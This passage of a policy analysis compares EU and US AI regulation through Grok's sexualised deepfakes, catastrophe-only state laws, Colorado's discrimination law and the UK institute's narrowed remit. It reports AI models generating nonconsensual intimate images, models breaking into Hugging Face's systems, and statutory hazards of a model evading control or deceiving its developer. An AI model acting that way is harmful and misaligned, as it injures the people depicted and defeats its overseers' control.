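Whether the platform duty covered Grok itself was less certain. Yaşar says this depends on whether Grok is a "related system" of X, a term the DSA does not define. The DSA's drafters were mainly thinking of recommendations, advertising and material posted by users, not of a platform that generates pictures itself. Yaşar thinks Grok may well qualify, since users can open it from a tab in X and xAI bought X in March 2025. If it does, X would have to assess the model and its safeguards as well as the posts. Vergnolle is more confident, concluding from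 the corporate and technical links that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system.

A platform law can therefore affect a model substantially when one group of companies owns both the platform and the model. A platform that licensed its model from an unrelated company could block certain requests or stop using the model, but probably could not retrain it.

### What platforms wrote in their risk assessments

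Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced mentioned Grok or assessed it as a possible risk. AI Forensics notes, however, that X described generative AI as a significant source of risk for illegal content, disinformation and fundamental rights. X's safeguards included labels for manipulated media and software that recognises known abuse images by their digital fingerprints, but this software cannot recognise an image that Grok has just created.

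According to Vergnolle, X also interpreted the protection of minors narrowly, focusing on age checks and minors' access to the platform. These measures do not help children whose photographs have been edited by strangers, and who may not use X at all. One report called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but still classified its spread as a "low risk item".

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a different weakness in Meta's reports. The Commission acknowledges that Meta identified scam advertisements as a risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission provisionally concludes that Meta did not study the scammers' methods closely enough, including their use of AI-generated fakes of public figures, and did not take effective measures. Meta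 can still contest this.

In November 2026 the Commission also provisionally found TikTok in breach over a feed that can lead users into "rabbit holes" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). That risk comes from the service's design, and platforms' first reports neglected such risks, according to the analysis CDT had cited. Three enforcement cases are a poor sample of all platform reports, because the Commission investigates where it suspects a problem. They do show that a mandatory list of harms can leave a large gap, since X had to assess gender-based violence but left out the feature that went on to cause it.

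The investigations are also slow. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach provisional findings. Vergnolle still treated the Grok case as undecided on 3 December 2026, ten months after it began. In July, the Commission approved X's action plan for complying with EU rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), but that did not settle the Grok investigation.

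The Commission can act before it makes a final decision. It may impose measures if X does not change its service significantly, or accept commitments from X to fix the problems (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).

### Whether Article 55 played a part

In January 2026 AI Forensics urged the AI Office to investigate whether xAI was keeping the commitments it had made by signing the Code. The Commission's announcement that month cited only the DSA, and its announcement about the new ban in December cited the DSA and the ban. Neither mentioned the systemic-risk duty in Article 55 or announced any step against xAI under that article. The AI Office was in regular contact with signatories, so it may have questioned xAI privately.

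The simplest explanation is timing. The Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2026, and by then X had restricted the tool and the AI Office had the summer's break-ins to deal with.

There was also some doubt about whether the duty covered the model that made the images. AI Forensics wrote only that Grok arguably qualified as a model with systemic risk, because X gave it a large audience. If xAI uses a separate, smaller model for images, that model might fall below the compute threshold even though Grok's text model is above it. The Commission could then have designated the image model because of its reach, but only through a separate decision.

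Even if the duty applied, the Code let xAI decide whether CSAM and NCII needed a full assessment (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). xAI's report to the AI Office is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what the company decided.

Vergnolle cites press reports of internal documents showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If that is correct, it is hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement to give staff responsible for systemic risks adequate resources. A team that small would also have struggled to test for weapons or cyberattack risks, so the company appears to have neglected safety in general rather than neglected one kind of harm to work on the other.

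The two laws may also have weakened each other. Recital 118 of the AI Act lets a platform's risk management under the DSA stand in for the model duty, which works only if the platform assesses the model. xAI could have pointed to X's risk reports, but X had not assessed Grok in them. The recital's exception for risks outside the DSA would not have applied, because the DSA covered this risk even though X had left it out.

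### Images made outside X

According to AI Forensics, the DSA's duty on large platforms does not cover Grok's own website and apps. This mattered because Grok produced much more explicit material there than it had posted on X. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, including deepfakes of politicians and people who might have been minors. The brief does not explain how its researchers chose these conversations, so they may not be typical of what people do on the site.

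Restrictions on X alone therefore moved part of the problem elsewhere. The Commission can bring a chatbot under the DSA, as it did with ChatGPT, if it qualifies as a very large platform or search engine, but Grok is probably too small. Vergnolle cites an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in late 2025. Even if half of them lived in the EU, Grok would fall short of the 45 million the law requires.

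Some DSA rules also apply to smaller services, including the requirement that every online platform remove illegal content once it knows about it. But Seck and Maier explain that these rules cover material people share on a platform, so they do little about an app that creates an image and sends it straight to the user.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) find in *Targeted and Ignored* that most of this harm is on small sites, many of them outside the EU. They searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 sites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They found 50 members, including about one in six of the women, depicted in or associated with such material.

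Only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images of themselves online at the time. Twenty-two members appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudification app next to a politician's biography or portrait. Such a page can do harm by inviting visitors to make an image, but "one in six" does not mean that all these women already appear in fake pornography.

### A ban in the AI Act

Parliament and the member states both proposed a ban within a few months of the scandal. They added it to the Digital Omnibus, which also delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The vote was on the whole package, so it does not measure support for the ban alone.

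The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The European Union's Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds two points to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

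*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes the two situations in which a provider breaks the law. In one, the system is meant for making the forbidden sexual material. In the other, the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no major technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A general chatbot is therefore not illegal just because a determined user might get such material out of it.

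A provider would break the rule if its chatbot undressed women in photographs whenever users asked, even if it advertised the chatbot for holiday pictures. A competitor that filters such requests, watches for abuse and fixes reported weaknesses would probably comply, even if users occasionally got past the filter. The European Union text also gives cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse as examples of safeguards.

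Open models are harder to control because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that someone who removes the safeguards is responsible for the modified system as if it were a new product. Developers of open models are therefore not liable for every misuse, but authorities must find people who may be anonymous or outside the EU.

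The ban is narrower than the harm that prompted it. It covers realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexual activity, so many of the bikini images from January would still be legal under it. Seck and Maier noted this after the two institutions had published their proposals. AI Forensics would also count pictures that remove a Muslim woman's hijab as abuse. The platform duty can cover such images because it applies to gender-based violence and fundamental rights generally. The table compares what each law covers.

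| | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | AI Act, Article 55 | AI Act, new ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Providers of AI systems of any size, and some users |
| Grok on X | Yes, if it is part of X or a related system | Only if the model counts as posing systemic risk | Yes |
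| Grok's own website | No | Only if the model counts as posing systemic risk | Yes |
| A small nudification site | No | Hardly ever | Yes |
| Sexualised bikini images | Yes, as part of a wider risk | Only if the provider finds the risk systemic | No |
| Maximum fine | 6% of yearly sales | 3% of yearly sales | €35 million or 7% of yearly sales |

The maximum fine under the ban is the higher of the two amounts for large companies, but Jarovsky notes that it is the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A nudification site with sales of €1 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €70,000, which it might treat as a business expense. Orders to take a system off the market could matter more to such companies than fines.

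#### Who enforces the ban

The AI Office would enforce the ban against Grok, because xAI developed both the chatbot and the underlying model. The Office can now also supervise AI built into very large platforms. National authorities deal with most other systems, including the typical nudification app, but not all of these authorities are ready. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, as The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports.

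The Commission used both laws from the first day. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, it sent information requests under the DSA to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they keep nudification apps from spreading. It also published draft guidelines on the ban, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Using both laws is sensible because a small developer abroad may ignore a European authority but cannot easily reach customers without app stores and search engines.

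Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The report appeared one day after the ban took effect, so it is better evidence of where enforcement has to start than of whether it will work.

### Separate laws responded, but none prevented the harm

Supporters of separate regimes can point to much in this case. The Commission opened an investigation about a month after the images began to spread widely, under a law that already named the kinds of harm involved. Legislators then closed part of the remaining gap within seven months. The new ban covers small systems that the systemic-risk duty would almost never reach, and enforcing the ban doesn't require proof that a fake nude is specific to frontier capabilities.

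But all of this happened after people had been harmed, and the harm was easy to foresee. xAI had offered adult content for months, the Code it had signed mentioned these images by name, and a tester could have found the problem by typing one sentence. If the Code had made these images a specified risk, xAI would have had to test for them, set a limit and let outside evaluators check its work.

Such a test would have taken little time from work on weapons or cyberattacks, so the dilution argument is weak for this harm. Testing for CSAM is legally riskier because producing the material is normally a crime. The Omnibus allows legitimate testing where national law provides a defence, so a provider would need to check that law first.

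The model duty could also have protected more people than the platform duty. A safeguard in the model against undressing people in images works on X, on Grok's own website and in other companies' apps, whereas a restriction on X works only on X.

Still, the missing entry in the Code is only partly to blame. The DSA was also preventive and named the harm, and the Commission could already enforce it. Under it, X should have assessed Grok before adding it to the platform, but X's reports did not mention Grok. There is little reason to think that xAI, which belongs to the same group, would have taken a longer list in a voluntary code much more seriously while nobody could yet enforce it. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or should first enforce those it has. If the Commission cannot get results on child abuse images, which hardly anyone disputes are illegal, it will have an even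 harder time with disinformation.

The case for one duty is strongest where the two laws meet. The platform's assessment did not deal with Grok properly and, as far as the public can tell, neither did the model provider's, although one group owned both companies. The Omnibus sets an order for applying the two laws but keeps them separate. When AI is built into a very large platform, the assessment under the DSA is now the "first point of entry", and the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. But according to a recital in the European Union text, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. X could therefore hand over documents about Grok in the DSA case and refuse to let the AI Office use them.

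That restriction protects companies' rights of defence, but it adds work when the regimes are separate. The AI Office may have to ask for the same evidence again, even though Commission departments enforce both laws.

The ban is also hard to copy for other societal harms. An official can usually tell that something is wrong with a fake nude by looking at it, but can't detect the dialect fault from any single answer. Even if legislators banned discriminatory systems in general terms, a provider would still need to measure the difference between groups to know whether it was complying.

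Grok's images also led to a new law partly because they were public. Researchers could collect thousands of them, and politicians could see them for themselves. If the same requests had been made in private conversations, counting them might have taken far longer. A system of separate bans, each passed after a scandal, will tend to cover the harms that outsiders can see. For harms like the dialect fault, someone with access to the model has to look for them before there is a scandal, which Article 55 was supposed to ensure.

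## US state laws that cover catastrophe alone

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the largest AI developers that cover only catastrophic hazards. Other state laws cover discrimination, and they mostly bind companies that sell or use decision-making software such as hiring tools. This split is the closest existing example of separate regimes, but it is new. California's catastrophe law already applies, while New York's and Illinois's start on 1 January 2027, as does Colorado's rewritten law on automated decisions.

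### One definition of catastrophe

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 to align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports.

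All three laws define "catastrophic risk" in the same words. In the text published in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

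- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk does not count if it comes from information that people could already find in much the same form outside an AI model. Falling share prices do not count as property damage.

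OpenAI's framework for the EU Code defines systemic risk with nearly the same figures as California's threshold, which the company seems to have carried over into its European documents.

The figures are a political choice. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and the final law's opening findings give no reason for choosing 50. New York's original bill was narrower in another way, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

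The laws apply to developers of "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including that of affiliated companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the main penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers.

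### What large developers must do

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it defines dangerous capabilities, tests for them, reduces the risks, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. The framework must also cover risks from using a model inside the company. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The table compares the main requirements in the AGORA text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

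| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if somebody is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Its own whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
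| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These duties are clearer than Article 55 of the EU AI Act. A company can tell from its computing records and accounts whether the law covers it, and does not have to decide which kinds of harm are systemic. The public also sees more than it does under the Code, whose signatories publish summaries only when necessary to address systemic risks.

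Duties can be clear without being strict, however. Developers choose their own thresholds, and none of the three laws lets the state block a model because those thresholds are too lenient. The strongest requirement is that a large developer must follow its own framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model that can guide a novice towards a weapon, releasing one anyway breaks the law. A developer that commits to less in its framework therefore has fewer obligations. The Code goes further by forbidding release until the risk is acceptable, but the provider still largely sets that limit.

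The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. The firm notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to check whether a developer follows its framework. The earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, and New York's negotiators dropped audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

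Illinois auditors will have access to unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditors' report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditors will check whether the developer has followed the law and its own procedures, but this won't show whether those procedures are good enough.

The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the full duties cover. The EU could fine the same company up to €15 million under Article 55, where the maximum is the higher of that sum and 3% of annual sales.

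The incident rules also leave out many near misses, so the regulator will learn of some dangers only after they have caused serious harm. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury, or if the harm amounts to a catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. No injuries were reported when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so OpenAI may have had no duty to tell California, even though the break-in combined two of the hazards that SB 53 is about.

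### The pathogen and the dialect fault under these laws

These laws were written for the case where a model helps someone develop a pathogen. The developer must state in its framework what level of biological ability it considers dangerous, then publish a summary of its tests when it releases the model. If it learns that somebody is about to release the pathogen, it must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours. Even in this case, a developer could argue that the definition doesn't apply because its model only repeated published research, and lawyers could dispute whether the definition covers an attack with 40 victims.

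The dialect fault falls outside the definition however much harm it does. Suppose a model's bias costs 100,000 job applicants $20,000 each in lost wages. The total is $2 billion, twice the property threshold, but the losses come from 100,000 separate decisions, lost wages are probably not property damage, and the model has done none of the three listed things. If the same fault led to 60 deaths through bad medical advice, it would still not be a catastrophic risk, because the deaths would not come from a single incident.

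The developer must list in its transparency report the languages its model supports, but it does not have to test how well the model serves people who speak those languages in different ways.

The three laws are also narrower than the Code's list of specified risks. They cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They cover harmful manipulation only if it amounts to a listed crime, such as theft by false pretences, and the model commits it without human oversight. The laws would not cover a campaign that used a model to mislead millions of voters, or the sexual images that Grok produced.

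### Why the laws stop at catastrophe

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the most expensive models without considering whether they were used in risky settings or for critical decisions. On that view, a small model used to decide who gets medical care could deserve more attention than a large one used to answer customers' questions.

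That is a criticism of a catastrophe-only law, yet a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only catastrophe. SB 53 kept the focus on very large models but replaced the duty of care with publication and reporting requirements. This change suggests that the burden on developers affected the bill's chances more than the range of harms it covered.

In between, an expert group that Newsom had asked for advice published a report. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, the group called for transparency and whistleblower protection to balance innovation with safeguards. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put the group's recommendations into law. The law's findings cite the report as evidence that advances in capabilities could create catastrophic risk. They also state the aim of not burdening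 smaller companies behind the frontier.

An earlier supporting statement in a California Legislature analysis also stressed that the bill applied only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. These are good reasons to cover few companies, but they are weak grounds for leaving out other harms. A law could ask the same five to eight companies to publish bias tests without burdening any others. Legislators may have thought that discrimination belonged in employment and civil rights law, but that argument does not appear in the findings.

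New York's explanation was mostly about wording. Governor Hochul said the original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A duty to prevent harm to equality would have been much harder to defend against that complaint than a threshold of 50 casualties, which is specific.

Laws limited to catastrophe also attracted wide support. Illinois's Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and its House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). SB 53's supporters included both groups worried about AI escaping human control and the Service Employees International Union, whose members are at greater risk from hiring software than most people. So a catastrophe law can win allies beyond the safety movement without covering the harms that concern them most.

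### Colorado drops its duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered many of the societal harms that catastrophe-only laws leave out. It required companies that made or used "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive state law on AI. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", and legislators tried repeatedly to revise it, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* recounts. They first postponed its start date from February to 30 June 2026.

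Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and the federal government moved to join the case on 24 April. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Governor Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The bill had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

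Colorado's replacement law has no general duty to prevent discrimination. EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties organisation, objects that legislators also removed the requirement for companies using these systems to run risk management programmes. The new law relies mainly on information and individual rights. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares this approach to the US credit-reporting law of 1970.

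Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. Suppose a hiring tool gives a dialect speaker a low score and the employer rejects them. The employer must already have told applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days it must explain in plain language what part the tool played, and on request it must name the tool and its developer. The applicant can correct false personal data and ask a person to reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

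Those rights could help this applicant, but they are poorly suited to finding the fault. The applicant's data may be accurate, and the law does not require the employer to correct a score. A human reviewer might notice that one good candidate had scored too low, but the pattern shows up only when someone compares many applicants, which the new law does not require.

#### Who is responsible for the model

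The hiring tool's maker must give employers a description of its training data, its known limitations and instructions for appropriate use. The underlying model's developer will often have no such duty. The law exempts general chatbots that nobody markets or intends for important decisions, if their usage policy forbids that use. An employer that uses a chatbot to rank applicants anyway would probably lose the exemption, because it intends the chatbot for that purpose, but the model's developer still would not have to document the model for the employer. A company does not count as a developer under the law if its component ends up in a hiring tool without the company's knowledge.

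A developer that sells its model specifically for hiring must provide documentation. But the law does not require it to look for the dialect fault, and if it does not know about the fault, it has nothing to disclose. CDT had warned during the dispute over the EU Code that rules for individual products would leave this gap.

The new law is weaker in some ways, but Goodwin notes that it reaches further into finance and health care, although most health-care providers are exempt from its main duties except when they make employment decisions. Ordinary discrimination law still applies. A court can divide fault between the tool's maker and the employer, and neither can use a contract to pass on the cost of its own discrimination. Both therefore have a financial reason to test the tool.

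Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins. For the fiscal year 2026–27, legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 for the work, assuming it needed two-fifths of one full-time employee. That year includes only the first six months of enforcement, but the department also has to write detailed rules. It is unlikely to run its own tests of hiring software with so little money.

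### Employment rules in Illinois and California

Illinois and California have both catastrophe laws and separate rules on discriminatory hiring software. Since January 2026, Illinois House Bill 3773 has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in decisions such as hiring and promotion. It also requires employers to tell people when they use AI for these purposes. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 confirm that the state's employment discrimination law applies to automated decisions, and require employers to keep records of them for four years.

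These employment rules are in one way stronger than the duty that Colorado abandoned, because they prohibit the result. An employer whose tool marks down an ethnic group cannot defend itself just by showing that its process was careful. But somebody has to discover the difference and link the dialect to a protected group. Even if the employer then stops using the tool, the same fault in the model could still affect people who use it for medical questions or official forms, which employment rules do not cover.

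*Global AI Governance Overview*, a 2026 review by Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, includes House Bill 3773 among more than 40 regulatory documents. It warns that a single AI decision can break several laws and lead to several penalties. Catastrophe laws and employment laws hardly overlap, because they cover different harms and mostly different companies. The three catastrophe laws are more likely to duplicate each other, since a developer may have to report one incident to three states. Because these laws share wording, one framework could probably satisfy all three, which limits the extra work.

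### Federal pressure on both kinds of law

The federal government has treated the two kinds of law differently so far. Colorado's was the first state AI law it challenged in court, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that the 2024 law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting systems designed to increase diversity.

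That argument threatens any law that requires companies to correct unequal results, as a law to remedy the dialect fault would. It does not obviously apply to SB 53, which does not mention race or sex. The case also raised developers' right to free speech, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports. A developer might try a similar argument against having to publish a safety framework, so the catastrophe laws could also face constitutional challenges.

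xAI's own choices show a similar split. It signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter in Europe, then sued over a discrimination law in Colorado. But the Code is voluntary and mostly leaves the treatment of discrimination to the provider, so the two choices are easy to reconcile.

A draft bill in Congress by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the draft covers state laws "related to AI development". SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 regulate AI development, whereas most of Colorado's new duties concern how companies use a tool. Depending on its wording, the draft could therefore suspend the catastrophe laws and leave much of the discrimination law in force.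 An AI safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a different bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws but also create a federal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. That could be a good exchange for catastrophic hazards, since no state has such a power. But if the federal duty covers only safety and the override extends to laws like Colorado's, people facing discrimination would lose state protection without gaining federal protection.

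The catastrophe laws are better suited to deferring to a federal system than Colorado's law is. California and New York can accept reports made under an equivalent federal system in place of those their own laws require, and Illinois can accept a federal system in place of its whole law if that system includes comparable audits. Colorado's law makes a similar allowance for lenders that already send notices under federal credit law, but no federal law covers algorithmic discrimination in general.

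### Whether separation made the difference

The state laws set clearer duties for catastrophic hazards, mainly because they list the hazards and set numerical limits. A law that also covered societal harms could do both. The EU Code has a single duty, yet it also names the catastrophic hazards that every signatory must assess, and providers must do more once they have identified them. A separate law may still have helped the states politically, because SB 315 might not have passed 110 to 0 with a section on discrimination.

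Putting the two duties in separate statutes probably also kept the catastrophe laws out of the Colorado dispute. If one statute had contained both, xAI's lawsuit could have delayed all of it, although a court can often strike down one part of a law and leave the rest.

Colorado ended up with weaker protection against societal harms than legislators had promised in 2024, though no weaker than before the state had any AI law. Regulating these harms separately from catastrophic hazards only partly explains this. Legislators had wanted to revise the 2024 law from the start, and the EU postponed its own rules on hiring tools even though they are in the same Act as the duty on model providers. Anti-discrimination rules for AI have met strong resistance both in separate laws and in a combined one.

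The larger problem with separate laws is that little protection remains when one of them fails. In the EU, a provider that follows the Code still has to consider discrimination when it looks for systemic risks, even if it then dismisses the risk. None of the three state catastrophe laws requires a frontier model's developer to consider discrimination, and the employment rules affect that developer mainly through its customers. A speaker of the dialect in Denver can get an explanation for a rejected job application, but these laws don't require the developer, the only company able to fix the fault everywhere, to find out that it exists.

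## Government bodies that narrowed their work to security risks

California, New York and Illinois left discrimination out of their catastrophe laws from the start. Britain and the United States have public bodies that initially covered both societal harms and catastrophic hazards. In 2025, after elections brought in new governments, ministers and officials moved to remove some of the societal harms from these bodies' work. The bodies test models and write guidance but cannot order companies to do anything, so they are better evidence of how politics affects a combined mandate than of how a legal duty works.

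### The British institute's first remit

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study the most advanced models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it four areas for early testing:

- capabilities that criminals or attackers could use, for example in cybercrime or chemical and biological science;
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, discrimination, privacy harms, psychological effects and damage to democracy;
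- the strength of the safeguards around a model;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control.

The dialect fault would have come under the second area, which the government did not rank below the others. The government expected to test for some societal impacts after a model's release, using data on how people use it. It also suggested research into measuring effects spread thinly across society, the kind the multitask model predicts an organisation will neglect.

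The AI Safety Institute announced in its third progress report that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, would become a research director and lead its work on societal impacts. The institute then had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It did not say how many would work on each kind of harm.

### Bias leaves the remit

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said in its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on criminal misuse of AI.

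Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in the statement to Parliament *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 remit, which named biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

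It may still be a fair account of how the staff spent their time. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank that wanted the institute to promote the use of AI instead, agreed that the institute had always worked mainly on extreme risks. ITIF thought the important change was that the institute would no longer commit to considering bias or disinformation. By that account, the change affected Britain's commitments more than its research.

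Michael Birtwistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's remit, according to Say, in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. In 2023 the government had named the Ada Lovelace Institute as one of the organisations whose work it would build on. Birtwistle said the government had earlier committed to dealing with such harms through the AI Security Institute, and that it was unclear whether it still had a plan for them. AI Now, an American research institute, had a different objection, which restoring bias to the remit would not have resolved. It was worried about the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, because it thinks advanced AI models are themselves a security risk when armed forces use them.

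Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) attributes the change to alignment with the new American government's priorities. The timing fits, since Britain and the United States had just refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons technology committee, Kyle (2025) instead cited public expectations of such a body and 18 months of rising capabilities relevant to national security. He did not claim that research on bias had held back research on weapons, though the letter would have been the obvious place to mention dilution if it had been a problem inside the institute.

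#### Where the work on bias was supposed to go

Kyle wrote that his department was already dealing with bias in other ways, citing its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing solutions to discrimination. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, a minister in the House of Lords said in October 2025 that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, under laws including those on equality and data protection.

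The chairs of the EU Code had used nearly the same argument seven months earlier, and it has the same weakness, because an equality regulator that examines one hiring tool cannot retrain the underlying model. Britain's arrangement has a further drawback, because the institute's officials are best placed to find the dialect fault early but are no longer supposed to concentrate on looking for it. AI companies let the institute test models before release, and a programme that supports fairer products does not provide that access.

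### What the institute has studied since

Some of the societal work continued. In late 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed "human influence" (how AI could change people's views and reduce their autonomy) and "societal resilience" (how society can cope as AI spreads through critical sectors) among its research areas. Bias was not on the list, although the institute presents the list only as examples. Its homepage featured its own large experiments, published in *Science*, on how conversational AI persuades people. Summerfield was still a research director.

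So the government kept some societal harms in its work alongside catastrophic hazards. It retained persuasion, and the same announcement that removed bias made sexual images of children a priority. Both can involve a criminal or a hostile state, which makes them easy to describe as security problems, whereas the dialect fault involves no attacker. Röttger and colleagues had separated the two kinds of risk in much the same way.

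The EU's drafters set different priorities, since the Code always requires a full assessment of manipulation but not of sexual images of children. Discrimination was removed from the priority list in both places, which suggests that it is unusually easy to leave out, whatever principle officials use to choose priorities.

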